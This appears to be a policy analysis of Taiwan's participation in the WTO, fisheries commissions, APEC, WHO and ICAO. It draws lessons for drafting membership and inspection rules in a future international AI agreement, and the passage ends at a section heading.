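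The first test of the relationship with China was a dispute over steel. China imposed temporary limits on steel imports in 2002. The two sides' industry associations had already set up a private channel for such disputes, but according to Kong, it failed because private bodies could not settle whether the limits complied with WTO rules. In November China notified Taiwan's mission that it wanted to talk, but addressed the mission as an economic and trade office. Taipei refused to talk until China used the proper title. China did so, and Kong dates a first meeting in Geneva to December and the start of talks to January 2003. Kong suggests Beijing had concluded that talks could not turn a customs territory into a state.

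The functional rule therefore made official contact less risky for Beijing but did not make it routine. Through 2025 neither government had brought a formal WTO case against the other, although they quarrelled over fruit, fish and tariffs.

The dispute over titles resumed within weeks of the steel talks. In February 2003 Supachai Panitchpakdi, the WTO's director-general, asked Taiwan to call its mission an "office", stop using diplomatic ranks, and avoid words implying sovereignty. He relied on the 1992 comparison with Hong Kong and Macao. Taipei suspected pressure from Beijing. *Taiwan*, a Taiwanese commentary on the website of the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization, concedes that Taiwan's envoy could not fully defend the delegation's name. Taiwan's own website still lists a permanent mission and a succession of ambassadors. The demands did not affect Taiwan's vote or its right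 to bring disputes.

### Fishing entities

Tuna cross oceans, so a catch limit that leaves out a large fleet achieves little. China and Taiwan catch more South Pacific albacore than anyone else, according to Saving Seafood, a fishing-industry news site. A new strategy for the stock sets a baseline of 56,096 tonnes a year for a part of the Pacific where roughly 65,000 tonnes were caught in 2024. Neither China's fleet nor Taiwan's has much reason to cut its catch if the other may fish freely.

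Taiwan could not join most fisheries treaties because they were open only to states. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 therefore extended its rules to "fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas, without defining the term. Five years later, negotiators in Honolulu used the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks* to turn the idea into a form of membership in the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages the region's tuna.

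An annex to the convention lets a fishing entity agree to be bound by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's records. The entity then takes part in the commission's work, "including decision-making", and must comply with the same obligations as the states. If the entity and another party cannot settle a dispute by agreement, either side may demand binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The entity may leave on a year's notice. These provisions apply only for the purposes of the convention.

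Fishing entities have fewer rights than states. Only the states that are parties choose the headquarters and executive director, and the chair must come from one of them. But an entity can participate without another government's approval, whereas Guam, French Polynesia and five other territories need authorisation from the state responsible for their international affairs, because a separate article of the convention covers them.

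Instead of the convention itself, Taiwan signed WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), a one-page text in which the conference invited "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part and Taipei declared that it intended to be bound. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the depositary, records in *Convention for the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks* that Taipei completed the process on 2 November 2004. China had demanded to join GATT before Taiwan, but it joined the fisheries commission a month after Taiwan did.

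Taiwan's obligations are substantial. WCPFC's *CMM 2025-02 38* (2025) sets annual limits on its longline catches of bigeye tuna, as it does for China, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and the United States. Other members' patrols may stop its boats on the high seas. WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026) records 653 inspections of Taiwanese vessels since 2008, more than of any other fleet. Inspectors noted possible infringements in about half of them. Chinese vessels came second, with 462.

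Inspection raised a problem that catch limits did not, because it meant one side's officials boarding the other's ships. The commission's boarding procedures therefore apply between a state and a fishing entity only after the state has notified the commission that they do. Seven governments had given notice by 2025, according to WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection*. China had not, so the procedures do not allow its 26 registered inspection vessels to board Taiwanese boats.

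Taipei initially disliked this arrangement. In a leaked American cable from 2006, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, a Taiwanese diplomat complained that the wording singled Taiwan out. It did, but it also keeps the Chinese coast guard from inspecting Taiwan's crews until Beijing sends a notification.

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) reached a similar result without rewriting its treaty, which admits only states. In 2001 it passed a resolution creating an Extended Commission, open also to entities whose vessels had recently caught the fish. The Extended Commission negotiates the quotas, and its decisions become those of the original commission unless the original commission decides otherwise. Taiwan joined in 2002 as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan". Beijing had little chance to contest the name because China does not belong to the commission.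 The CCSBT's boarding procedures define a fishing entity circularly, as one that has been admitted to the Extended Commission, so the members do not have to describe what Taiwan is.

This method is quicker than amending a treaty, and existing members can use it on their own authority. Its weakness is that the states-only commission still makes the final decisions, so members of the larger body depend on it not to overrule them.

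China has adapted to these arrangements. It and the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity" both signed the final act of the talks that set up a South Pacific fisheries body, according to SPRFMO (2023). China's proposal to the Atlantic tuna commission, *2025-2027 Bigeye catch limit suggested by China* (ICCAT, 2024), lists Chinese Taipei separately, with a limit of 10,426 tonnes a year, about twice what China proposed for itself.

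### When another government must consent

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), founded by China and based in Beijing, shows how a membership rule can look open and still exclude Taiwan. Its charter lets any member of the World Bank's main lending arm or the Asian Development Bank apply, and Taiwan belongs to the latter. But if an applicant is not sovereign, or does not conduct its own international relations, the AIIB member responsible for those relations must present or approve the application.

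On 31 March 2015, Taiwan applied to become a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Two weeks later Beijing announced that Taiwan would not be a founding member but could join later under an appropriate name. Governments signed the bank's charter that June. In 2016 the bank's president, Jin Liqun, said that Taiwan would have to apply through China's finance ministry, and Taipei refused. Hong Kong, which accepts that Beijing is responsible for its foreign affairs, joined in 2017.

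Applying through Beijing would have meant conceding that Beijing could represent Taiwan. *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (2022), published by Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, holds that only Taiwan's elected government may represent its people internationally. Money was not an obstacle, and the name might have been negotiable.

A rule that requires no sponsor does not guarantee entry either. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, is open to "any State or separate customs territory". China applied on 16 September 2021, and Taiwan followed six days later under its WTO name. Beijing declared its opposition to Taiwan's application the next day.

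Neither application had moved to formal negotiations by the end of 2025. At their November meeting in Melbourne, the members agreed to open talks with Uruguay and named the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Indonesia and Cambodia as possible candidates for 2026. Costa Rica was already negotiating. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up Taiwan's entry for fear of Beijing's reaction, or China's over doubts about its record on subsidies and trade pressure. If China entered first, it would gain a veto over Taiwan. The 1992 understanding addressed this risk by linking the two entries, but the CPTPP has no equivalent.

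### A clause for AI computing

An AI agreement that limited or monitored computing power could define its members by what they control, as the fisheries treaties do:

> Any jurisdiction may join this agreement if it licenses or hosts AI computing facilities that draw more than 100 megawatts, or supplies advanced AI processors made in its territory, and if its authorities control that activity without needing another government's approval. It joins by written notice to the depositary. It takes part in decisions and accepts inspection on the same terms as every other member. Membership is solely for the purposes of this agreement.

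A site of 100 megawatts can run tens of thousands of the processors used to train large models. The United States and China would qualify several times over. Taiwan would qualify as a supplier even if it had few large data centres, and it controls its own exports. In June 2025 it began requiring its companies to obtain a licence before exporting to Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip firms. Texas approves buildings but does not control its own exports, so the autonomy test should keep it out. Kosovo and Palestine would not qualify unless they built a very large facility.

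Hong Kong is harder to place. It runs its own export licensing, and if it hosted a large enough data centre, Beijing could argue that it deserved a seat alongside China's. Washington would probably object, though it would struggle to explain why autonomy counted for Taipei and not for Hong Kong. The clause also leaves out the Netherlands unless it has a large enough data centre, because Dutch companies make the machines that print advanced chips but not the processors themselves. Most poorer countries would have no seat, and they could fairly complain that AI will affect them too. An agreement could let them attend and speak while the jurisdictions with computing power decided on inspections.

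Beijing would resist most strongly, and its past proposals suggest how. It could ask for the words "of China" after Taiwan's name, as it did in 2000, or for a sponsorship rule like the AIIB's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes efforts to bring Taiwan into the UN as attempts to create "two Chinas", and Beijing would see a seat with an equal vote in an AI treaty similarly. But China could also gain from Taiwan's membership. If it accepted a limit on its own computing power, it would want to know how many processors Taiwanese factories sent to American data centres, and it could not hold Taipei to any reporting duty unless Taipei were a member.

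Taipei's main worry would be the inspections. Chinese officials in a Taiwanese chip factory would be a security and commercial risk, since China is trying to build the same chips. An AI agreement could address this by adapting the Pacific tuna commission's rule, under which a state's notification is enough to start inspections, to require both members to agree first. Inspectors from other countries could check the factories and report the totals, but this would weaken the agreement if Beijing did not trust them.

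Governments facing separatists would also worry that a breakaway territory could try to build what it needs to qualify for a treaty. Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia, attracted cryptocurrency miners with cheap electricity. A cut-off date would keep such territories out. When ICCAT's members agreed in 2019 to amend their convention to admit fishing entities, they restricted the offer to those that had cooperating status by July 2013, which in practice meant Taiwan. An AI clause could likewise admit only jurisdictions that met the test on the day negotiations began.

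### Could governments agree to this now?

One objection is that these rules date from an easier time. GATT's drafters in 1947 were thinking of colonies and did not design Article XXXIII for Taiwan. China accepted Taiwan's entry to the WTO in 2001 because it badly wanted to join too. Its economy is now much larger, and it has less need of favours. Where China has had the most influence over the rules, it has kept control over who enters. The AIIB requires a sponsor, and WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in 2026, is open only to states. The UN's 2023 treaty on life in the high seas does not let fishing entities join either.

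The ICCAT amendment is the best evidence against this view. China was a member when the commission adopted the text in 2019, three years after Beijing cut off official contacts with Taipei. But Taiwan had fished in the Atlantic for decades and had long taken part in ICCAT's meetings, so members were improving the status of a participant they already dealt with. Taiwan has no comparable record in AI governance. The closest is its participation in APEC, where members call themselves "economies".

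The objection is therefore strong against a new worldwide treaty negotiated by consensus with Beijing, but much weaker against an agreement that starts small. Its founders could open membership to any state or WTO member. This would rely on a decision that China accepted in 2001 and avoid a new argument over what counts as control of computing. The founders would also have to settle the order of entry before inviting Beijing. If China joined first and new members needed unanimous approval, Taiwan would be left out. A commitment to approve both at the same meeting would prevent this, but Taiwan might then have to wait until China finished negotiating.

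## APEC: a forum where China, Taiwan and the United States already adopt AI texts

Taiwan already belongs to APEC, whose 21 members also include China, Hong Kong, Japan, Russia and the United States. In 2025 APEC's leaders adopted a five-year plan for AI. China hosted the forum in 2026. By then Beijing was refusing to talk to Taiwan's president, so the year was a hard test of the formula that lets Taiwan attend.

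### Separate rooms in one hotel

APEC began in 1989 with twelve governments and no founding treaty. According to an extract in British diplomatic files, FCO Hong Kong Department's *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991), ministers at the second meeting described it as a "non-formal forum" for representatives of "economies". They also named three economies outside the forum, "the PRC, Taiwan and Hong Kong", as important to the region's prosperity. Because members took part as economies, they did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state, and Hong Kong could join while still a British colony.

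According to a briefing in the same British files, Beijing suggested that China should become a member and that Hong Kong and Taiwan should attend as observers. APEC's ministers decided instead that all three should join together, so China could not join first and then help decide whether to admit Taiwan. A year later, GATT's members accepted that China would join before Taiwan.

South Korea, which was due to host the next ministerial meeting, took on the negotiations. It had diplomatic relations with Taipei and was seeking them with Beijing, which it established in 1992. In August 1991 its officials shuttled between the Chinese, Taiwanese and Hong Kong delegations, who were in separate rooms of the same Seoul hotel. A Hong Kong official's account of the talks, also in the files of the FCO Hong Kong Department, describes two sticking points.

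The first issue was Taiwan's name. Taipei had proposed several names that implied sovereignty, but the Koreans insisted on the Olympic name, "Chinese Taipei". The second issue was who could represent Taiwan. Beijing wanted to exclude everyone from Taiwan's foreign ministry. Under the Korean compromise, any Taiwanese official except the foreign minister or vice-minister could lead the delegation, and foreign ministry staff up to the rank of director-general could attend under their official titles. Both sides accepted shortly before APEC's senior officials met in the Korean city of Gyeongju.

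The three joined in Seoul that November. The joint statement (APEC, 1991) lists Chinese Taipei between Singapore and Thailand, as if alphabetized under T.

APEC was the first intergovernmental organisation Taipei had joined since losing China's UN seat in 1971. *No Need to Beg China?* (2016), a study based partly on interviews with people involved, argues that the admission depended on changes inside Taiwan and in its surroundings and on the course of the negotiations, as well as on Beijing's attitude. The Hong Kong official's account fits this view, because the ministers' insistence on joint entry meant that China would have stayed outside too if it had refused every compromise on Taiwan.

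### What the 1991 memorandum fixed

Taipei and Beijing each signed a memorandum of understanding with APEC, and the texts differ, so the two governments can mean different documents when they cite "the memorandum". According to Taiwan's foreign ministry, as reported by Taiwan News, Taipei's memorandum does not mention the one-China principle and entitles Taiwan to take part on an equal basis with other members. The ministry says that in Beijing's memorandum, APEC was "taking note of" the principle. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a claim means acknowledging that someone has made it, without agreeing with it.

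The memorandum predates APEC's leaders' summits, which began in 1993, so the question of who attends in place of Taiwan's president is settled by custom. Taiwan sends an envoy, usually a business executive or a former official. The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Attending the APEC Summit, Too* (2023) describes an unwritten rule that the envoy must be a civilian outside government, which fits Beijing's claim that Taiwan takes part as an economic entity. Taipei has responded by choosing people whom other leaders want to meet. In 2023 it sent Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, for the seventh time.

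APEC's members decide by consensus, and its declarations create no legal duties. This makes Taiwan's presence easier for Beijing to accept, because adopting an APEC text with Taipei does not mean concluding a treaty with it. The drawback is that members promise each other very little.

### Four texts on AI

APEC leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030 at their meeting of 31 October and 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, the city where South Korea had announced the compromise 34 years earlier. The initiative aims to promote growth through AI, help all members take part by sharing knowledge and training, and attract investment in data centres and energy. The leaders encourage each economy to voluntarily review its own readiness for AI, and they support training for civil servants, workers and small businesses. They also acknowledge South Korea's plan to fund and run an Asia-Pacific AI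 Center itself.

The document is more specific about follow-up than about actions. Two standing bodies of officials, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, are to review progress together every year, with a final review in 2030. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the document (APEC, 2025). The closest passage is a promise to continue efforts to improve AI's "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability".

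Security had a larger place at the High-Level Forum on AI, which China hosted in Chengdu on 24 July 2026. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) puts secure development and deployment first among four areas of cooperation. It encourages members to share practices for building reliable and secure AI infrastructure, and to consider policies that address risks, though it does not name any. Its most specific passage, on open-source models, encourages members to support projects "that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so China accepted language that applies to its own industry. The participants firmly committed only to holding policy dialogues on AI at the steering group's plenary meetings.

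APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held separate talks alongside the summit. In the innovation section of their Shenzhen Outlook, the leaders (2026) mention AI by name only to commend the Gyeongju initiative, and otherwise write of "digital and emerging technologies". They encourage economies to address data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of such technologies "for malicious purposes". This wording would cover a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a bank, but not a model that acts against its developer's instructions.

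In a companion statement on employment (APEC, 2026), the leaders promise to support retraining, help small firms adopt new technology, and protect workers' rights. They make the Human Resources Development Working Group responsible for follow-up.

The AI passages in these texts do not address catastrophic risks such as loss of control over AI systems or their use to build biological weapons, and members do not promise to test models, publish results or report incidents. This is partly because APEC's remit is economic and partly because it works by consensus, so any of the 21 members can refuse a phrase it dislikes. The texts are good evidence that Beijing, Taipei and Washington can adopt the same document on AI, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the same obligations, because the texts require almost nothing of them.

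### Seventeen rounds of talks

Taipei began negotiating over the 2026 meetings before China was confirmed as host. A member of its delegation told the Taiwanese broadcaster SET that the talks started in late 2024, when China sought the role at APEC's meetings in Peru, and began with whether Taiwan would agree to it (*爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例*, 2026). Taiwan had some leverage then because members choose hosts by consensus. That year China pledged in writing to the other members to facilitate every delegate's "smooth and safe participation in APEC meetings", according to Focus Taiwan's *Gov't says Taiwan a full APEC member, blasts TAO's 'one-China' remark* (2026). Ministers' joint statements in 2024 and 2025, which China supported, also stressed that members take part on an equal footing.

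China and Taiwan held 17 rounds of talks between November 2024 and the end of the Shenzhen summit, according to a Taiwanese official in Webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). Taipei wanted equal treatment, and assurances that its delegates could enter, move around and leave China safely. It had no staff stationed in China and had to plan everything from home. The talks continued even though Beijing refuses to talk to President Lai Ching-te, whom it calls a separatist. APEC gave officials on both sides a practical reason to meet without Beijing having to deal with Lai.

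Much of the year went smoothly. More than 400 Taiwanese delegates from over 25 ministries and agencies went to APEC meetings in China. In September the labour minister, Hung Sun-han, attended one in Nanjing, a rare ministerial visit according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026). He said on his return that he had the same rights as other members and had met no "downgrading", according to Focus Taiwan's *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting* (2026).

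In the same month, however, China kept Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, out of a meeting in Guangzhou on small and medium-sized businesses. It cited political reasons, according to the Taiwanese official. The 1991 compromise, as the Hong Kong official described it, barred only the foreign minister and vice-minister from leading a delegation, so Kung should have qualified. Hung's visit shows that Beijing was not excluding all ministers, so it seems to have judged Kung or his meeting separately, which the compromise did not provide for.

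### An invitation by email

On 2 November Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, confirmed that China had emailed Taiwan its invitation to the leaders' summit. He protested but said Taiwan would still attend (Hsieh 2026, *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*, for Taiwan's public broadcaster).

Taipei was comparing the email with what happened in 2014, when China last hosted. That year Taipei asked for an official of at least vice-ministerial rank to bring the invitation, and a deputy director of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office delivered it by hand. The two governments were holding regular official talks at the time. In 2001, when China first hosted, Beijing sent a fax and refused the envoy Taiwan had chosen, and Taiwan stayed away from the summit.

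Taiwanese commentators disagreed about how serious the email was. Hung Pu-chao (2026), in *中國APEC穿小鞋 台灣會員事實不變*, called it a deliberate slight that brought the one-China principle into a multilateral body. He still wanted Taiwan to attend, because staying away in 2001 had not stopped Chinese pressure and had deprived Taiwan of a chance to speak.

In *一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, the policy researcher Lu Yun-hsiang (2026) distinguished courtesy from rights in assessing China's emailed invitation to Taiwan. The email used Taiwan's correct APEC name, and APEC's hosting guidelines do not require hosts to deliver invitations in person. Nobody had shown that China treated other members differently, and Premier Cho Jung-tai told the legislature that he did not know how other members had received their invitations. Lu pointed out that Taipei could check the timing, because the guidelines ask hosts in principle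 to send formal invitations at least eight weeks before a meeting, which for Shenzhen meant by 23 September.

Lu's approach is more useful for Taipei. Other members have little reason to argue with Beijing about an email, but they can support a complaint about a missed deadline or unequal treatment under a shared rule without taking a position on Taiwan's status.

Beijing denied that it had broken any rule. Asked about the email on 4 November, Zhu Fenglian of the Taiwan Affairs Office said that China handled Taiwan's participation under the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practices, and that "the Taiwan region" could attend if it followed them. Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026) carried her remarks, and China's foreign ministry repeated the position a week later. Taipei also relies on the memorandum and established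 practice, but disputes that either includes the one-China principle. It had asked Beijing to repeat the hand delivery of 2014.

On 12 November Lai named Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, as his envoy, a job Shih had also done in 2007. Before flying to Shenzhen, Shih called Taiwan an indispensable partner in the AI industry and its supply chains, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). He attended the summit and returned on 19 November.

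The next day a member of the delegation told SET that China's handling of the invitation was a special case and would not become a precedent. Taipei was in effect adding its own saving clause after the event, which helps Taiwan refuse the same treatment later but binds nobody else. Because Beijing cites "established practices" as a condition of attendance, each exception Taiwan accepts could become one of those practices.

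### The host controls entry

APEC membership gives Taiwan a claim to attend, but the host sends the invitations and controls the border, and no APEC body can make it admit a delegate. In May Taiwan's foreign ministry said it would present the memorandum to the APEC Secretariat if China interfered. The Secretariat can remind a host of the text but cannot punish the host for ignoring it. The IOC was better able to defend the Olympic formula because it could discipline the host as well as the team.

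Friendlier hosts also use this discretion. Before the 2025 summit, South Korea told Taiwan that it would not send a mid-level official to greet Taiwan's envoy, Lin Hsin-i, because the two governments had no diplomatic relations and past hosts had not sent one. After Taiwan's foreign ministry objected, South Korea provided a proper reception, according to Taiwan News.

AI summits also move from one host to another, so their organisers would face the same problem. The best time to secure a participant's access is before the others agree on the host, because afterwards the host has less to lose. China made its 2024 pledge at the right time, but "smooth and safe participation" was too general to settle who could attend, and China could say it had kept its word to the 400 delegates it admitted. A stronger pledge would let every member choose its own delegates within agreed ranks and commit the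 other members to meeting online or elsewhere if the host refused a delegate.

Even this would not help much at a leaders' summit, because presidents are unlikely to move one over a dispute about a single minister. It suits technical meetings better, since they are easier to move and attract less publicity.

### Could APEC's working groups test AI models?

APEC's working groups already have some of what AI testing would need. In Shenzhen, the leaders promised to cooperate more on standards and on "conformity assessment", the procedures for checking that a product meets a standard. The telecommunications group has had an arrangement for this since 1998. Participating members can accept test reports from one another's laboratories for telephone and network equipment, so manufacturers need not repeat the tests in each market. Each member chooses whether to join, and Taiwan and the United States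 both take part.

A modest AI project could build on the Chengdu wording about open-source models. The Digital Economy Steering Group could ask members' laboratories to run the same tests on one published model, such as how readily it helps with online fraud, and compare their results. Nobody would have to disclose trade secrets, since anyone can download the model. Taiwan would take part as a full member under a name everyone has already accepted. Six of the ten founding members of the international evaluation network belong to APEC (Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States), and so does China.

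Such a project would still face serious obstacles. Any member, including Russia, could block it. Britain, which has one of the strongest public testing institutes, is outside APEC, as are the European Union and India. The officials who attend the steering group mostly work on trade and digital policy, so governments would have to send different people. The tests would also cover a narrow range of dangers, because governments are unlikely to share results on biological weapons or advanced hacking with 20 others in any forum.

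APEC is less suited to incident reporting. A government that discovers a dangerous AI system at large may need to warn others within hours and may want to tell only one or two of them, but the joint review of the AI initiative happens once a year. APEC could do slower work, such as agreeing on a common form for describing incidents or comparing cases of AI-enabled fraud after investigators have finished. The leaders' language on scams and deliberate misuse would give officials a basis for this work.

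How far APEC can go on AI safety may depend on what Beijing will tolerate. Beijing accepts Taiwan in APEC as an economy, but it could argue that work on dangerous AI is a matter of national security, which it regards as the business of states. Taipei would also have to decide whether a contentious project was worth another dispute over its seat. Officials who want AI testing in APEC would therefore do best to present it as product standards and consumer protection, and leave the gravest risks to a body with fewer members and stricter secrecy rules.

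## Observer seats and guest invitations in health, aviation and the UN

Taiwan is a full member of APEC, but the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), admit only states as full members. In recent decades, Taiwan has obtained at most permission to attend their meetings. This permission comes in several grades, which differ mainly in who can withdraw them.

| Grade | Example | Who grants it | How it ends |
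|---|---|---|---|
| Standing observer | Palestine at the UN | Member states, by a vote of the General Assembly | Member states vote again |
| Invited observer | Taiwan at the World Health Assembly, 2009–2016 | WHO's Director-General, by letter, one meeting at a time | The Director-General sends no letter the next year |
| Guest | Taiwan at the 2013 assembly of the UN aviation agency | The chair or host | The meeting closes |
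| Technical attendance | Taiwanese doctors at WHO expert meetings | WHO staff, in practice with Beijing's approval | Staff turn down the next application |

At the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, observers may attend open sessions and read non-confidential documents. They may speak if the president invites them and the Assembly agrees.

Labels for participants are looser outside the UN. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan attended a multinational defence-industry meeting in March 2026 in an advisory capacity, which a Taiwanese defence researcher called an upgrade from its earlier observer status. Officials did not disclose who represented Taiwan or what they did there.

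### Eight letters from Geneva

The World Health Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in 1972, a year after the UN did. From 1997 Taiwan's diplomatic allies repeatedly proposed that the Assembly invite Taiwan as an observer, and the other members refused. In 2007 President Chen Shui-bian applied for full membership under the name "Taiwan", and they refused that too.

The seat became available after Taiwan changed government. Ma Ying-jeou, who became president in May 2008, accepted the "1992 consensus", which Beijing had made its condition for official talks. Under this formula both sides hold that there is one China, and in his party's account each may say what that means. At the end of 2008 China's leader, Hu Jintao, said the two sides could discuss how Taiwan might take part in international organisations, provided that this did not create "two Chinas". In April 2009 WHO's Director-General,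 Margaret Chan, wrote to Taiwan's health minister inviting his department to that year's Assembly as an observer, under the name "Chinese Taipei".

The letter avoided a vote. Beijing could drop its objection without any member endorsing a text on Taiwan, and Taiwan's allies stopped submitting their proposal. But each invitation covered a single meeting, so Taiwan needed a new one every spring. The agreed name also did not apply to the rest of WHO's work. In a 2010 internal memo, WHO told staff to use "Taiwan, Province of China" in publications, and Ma's government protested when a Taiwanese legislator made the memo public in 2011.

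In January 2016 Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects the 1992 consensus, won the presidency. Chan's 2016 invitation arrived only in May, two weeks before the inauguration, and was the first to cite the one-China principle and Resolution 2758. Tsai's health minister attended anyway, as "Chinese Taipei". Tsai declined to endorse the consensus, Beijing suspended official contacts in June, and Taiwan has not been invited since 2016.

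The Director-General formally had the power to decide. Steven Solomon, a senior WHO lawyer, explained in 2020 that a Director-General sends such an invitation only when member states clearly support it, and that they no longer agreed. In practice, Beijing controlled the seat, because enough governments follow its lead to prevent agreement.

On 18 May 2026, Taiwan's allies again proposed inviting it to the Assembly. The Assembly held its usual debate, with two speakers on each side (Focus Taiwan, *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*). Palau's health minister, Raynold Oilouch, argued that excluding Taiwan weakens disease surveillance, and that neither Resolution 2758 nor the Assembly's own 1972 resolution lets another government represent Taiwan. Paraguay's deputy health minister supported him. China's ambassador in Geneva and a Pakistani diplomat spoke against the proposal. A Chinese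 delegate said China would not accept Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Reuters, *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*, 2026). The Assembly's president left the item off the agenda, and Taiwan missed the meeting for the tenth year in a row.

Beijing openly links Taiwan's attendance at the World Health Assembly to Taiwan's domestic politics. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026) that Taiwan has "no basis, reason or right" to attend without the central government's approval. The ministry blamed what it called the separatist stance of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) for destroying the political foundation for Taiwan's participation.

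Several governments without diplomatic ties to Taipei disagree with Beijing about Taiwan's participation in WHO. In *Support for Taiwan's meaningful engagement with the WHO in 2026* (Australian Office in Taipei, 2026), nine foreign representative offices in Taipei, including those of Australia, Britain, Germany and Japan, backed an observer seat for Taiwan. The American office was not among them. The United States, Taiwan's most powerful supporter, had left WHO that January and no longer had a vote in the World Health Assembly.

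### Counting the technical meetings

Most of WHO's expert work takes place in smaller meetings on subjects such as vaccines and influenza. Taiwan's government counted 187 applications to attend these meetings between 2009 and 2019, of which WHO accepted 57, or about 30 percent. Taiwan held its Assembly seat for eight of those eleven years, so the seat evidently did not bring routine access to the expert work. The total combines the years before and after 2016, so it does not show how much access declined after 2016.

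China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that over the previous year the central government had approved applications from 18 Taiwanese experts to join WHO technical activities, on subjects including immunisation strategy and digital health. This does not contradict Taipei's figure, which counts meetings and includes refusals, because Beijing's counts people and leaves out how many applied.

Beijing can control Taiwanese experts' contacts with WHO. In 2005 WHO's secretariat and China signed a memorandum, which they did not publish, on how the secretariat should handle these contacts. It gave China's health ministry a role in approving them. A Taiwanese virologist may therefore attend a meeting, but on terms that Taipei rejects, because Beijing presents each approval as proof that it looks after Taiwan's health interests.

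### The contact point, SARS and COVID-19

Taiwan has a separate link to WHO for emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, each state names an office that WHO can reach at any hour. In January 2009, three months before Chan's first letter, WHO agreed that Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control could act as a contact point, deal with WHO directly and read WHO's restricted website on current outbreaks. Taiwan kept this arrangement after it lost its Assembly seat.

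China and Taiwan disagree about how well the arrangement works. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Taiwan has "unimpeded" exchanges with WHO and can promptly obtain and report information about emergencies. In 2020 Taiwan's health officials complained that WHO did not post their reports on the restricted website, where other governments could have read them. If so, Taiwan could receive warnings but could not easily send its own to other governments.

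Supporters of Taiwan's participation often cite the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Taiwan reported its first cases in mid-March. American disease specialists arrived within days, but WHO's experts did not arrive until 3 May, after Beijing had agreed. WHO eventually counted 346 probable cases in Taiwan and 37 deaths.

The delay explains only part of the harm. Much of the spread in Taiwan began inside Taipei's Heping Hospital, where staff missed an infected patient, and the authorities sealed the building in late April. Canada, a WHO member throughout, had 251 cases and 43 deaths, many of them also from infections in hospitals. WHO's presence would probably have helped Taiwan's doctors recognise the disease sooner, though nobody can say how many infections that would have prevented.

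The start of COVID-19 is harder to interpret. On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control emailed WHO about reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, mentioned that patients were in isolation and asked for more information. Taiwanese officials later said that any public-health professional would have understood isolation as a hint that the disease spread between people. WHO replied that the email did not mention person-to-person spread. WHO had also learned of the cluster that day from other sources, so the claim that it ignored a unique Taiwanese warning is weak.

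Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan the same day, without waiting for WHO, and in mid-January two of its experts visited the city at Beijing's invitation. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Its success shows that a well-prepared government can act early without a seat at the Assembly, but not that exclusion is harmless, because most governments are less prepared and Taiwan had kept its contact point with WHO.

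WHO's practice of listing Taiwan as part of China directly harmed Taiwan at the end of January 2020, when Italy included it in a ban on flights from China even though it then had few COVID-19 cases. Taiwan's foreign ministry blamed WHO's classification. An observer seat would not have prevented this, since WHO staff were already using "Taiwan, Province of China" during the years when Taiwan attended as "Chinese Taipei".

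### One aviation assembly

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets rules for air safety, holds an assembly every three years. In 2013 the president of its governing council invited Taiwan's aviation authority as his guest, under the name "Chinese Taipei". The US Congress had passed a law that summer telling the State Department to seek observer status for Taiwan. But ICAO's spokesman later said the agency had invited Taiwan because China asked it to.

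ICAO issued the invitation during Ma's presidency and did not renew it afterwards. When the next assembly opened in September 2016, four months into Tsai's term, ICAO said it followed the UN's one-China policy and had made no arrangements for Taiwan. Taiwanese officials travelled to Montreal and met friendly delegations outside the hall. ICAO has not invited Taiwan to any of the three assemblies since.

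The functional case for a seat is clearer in aviation than in health, because Taiwan's controllers manage a busy block of international airspace whether or not ICAO invites them. They have to follow rules they have no part in drafting, and they get some of ICAO's technical material through other governments and industry. When China opened northbound flights on M503, a route close to the middle of the Taiwan Strait, in January 2018 without Taipei's agreement, Taipei objected on safety grounds but had no seat from which to raise the matter in ICAO.

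### Palestine and the price of full membership

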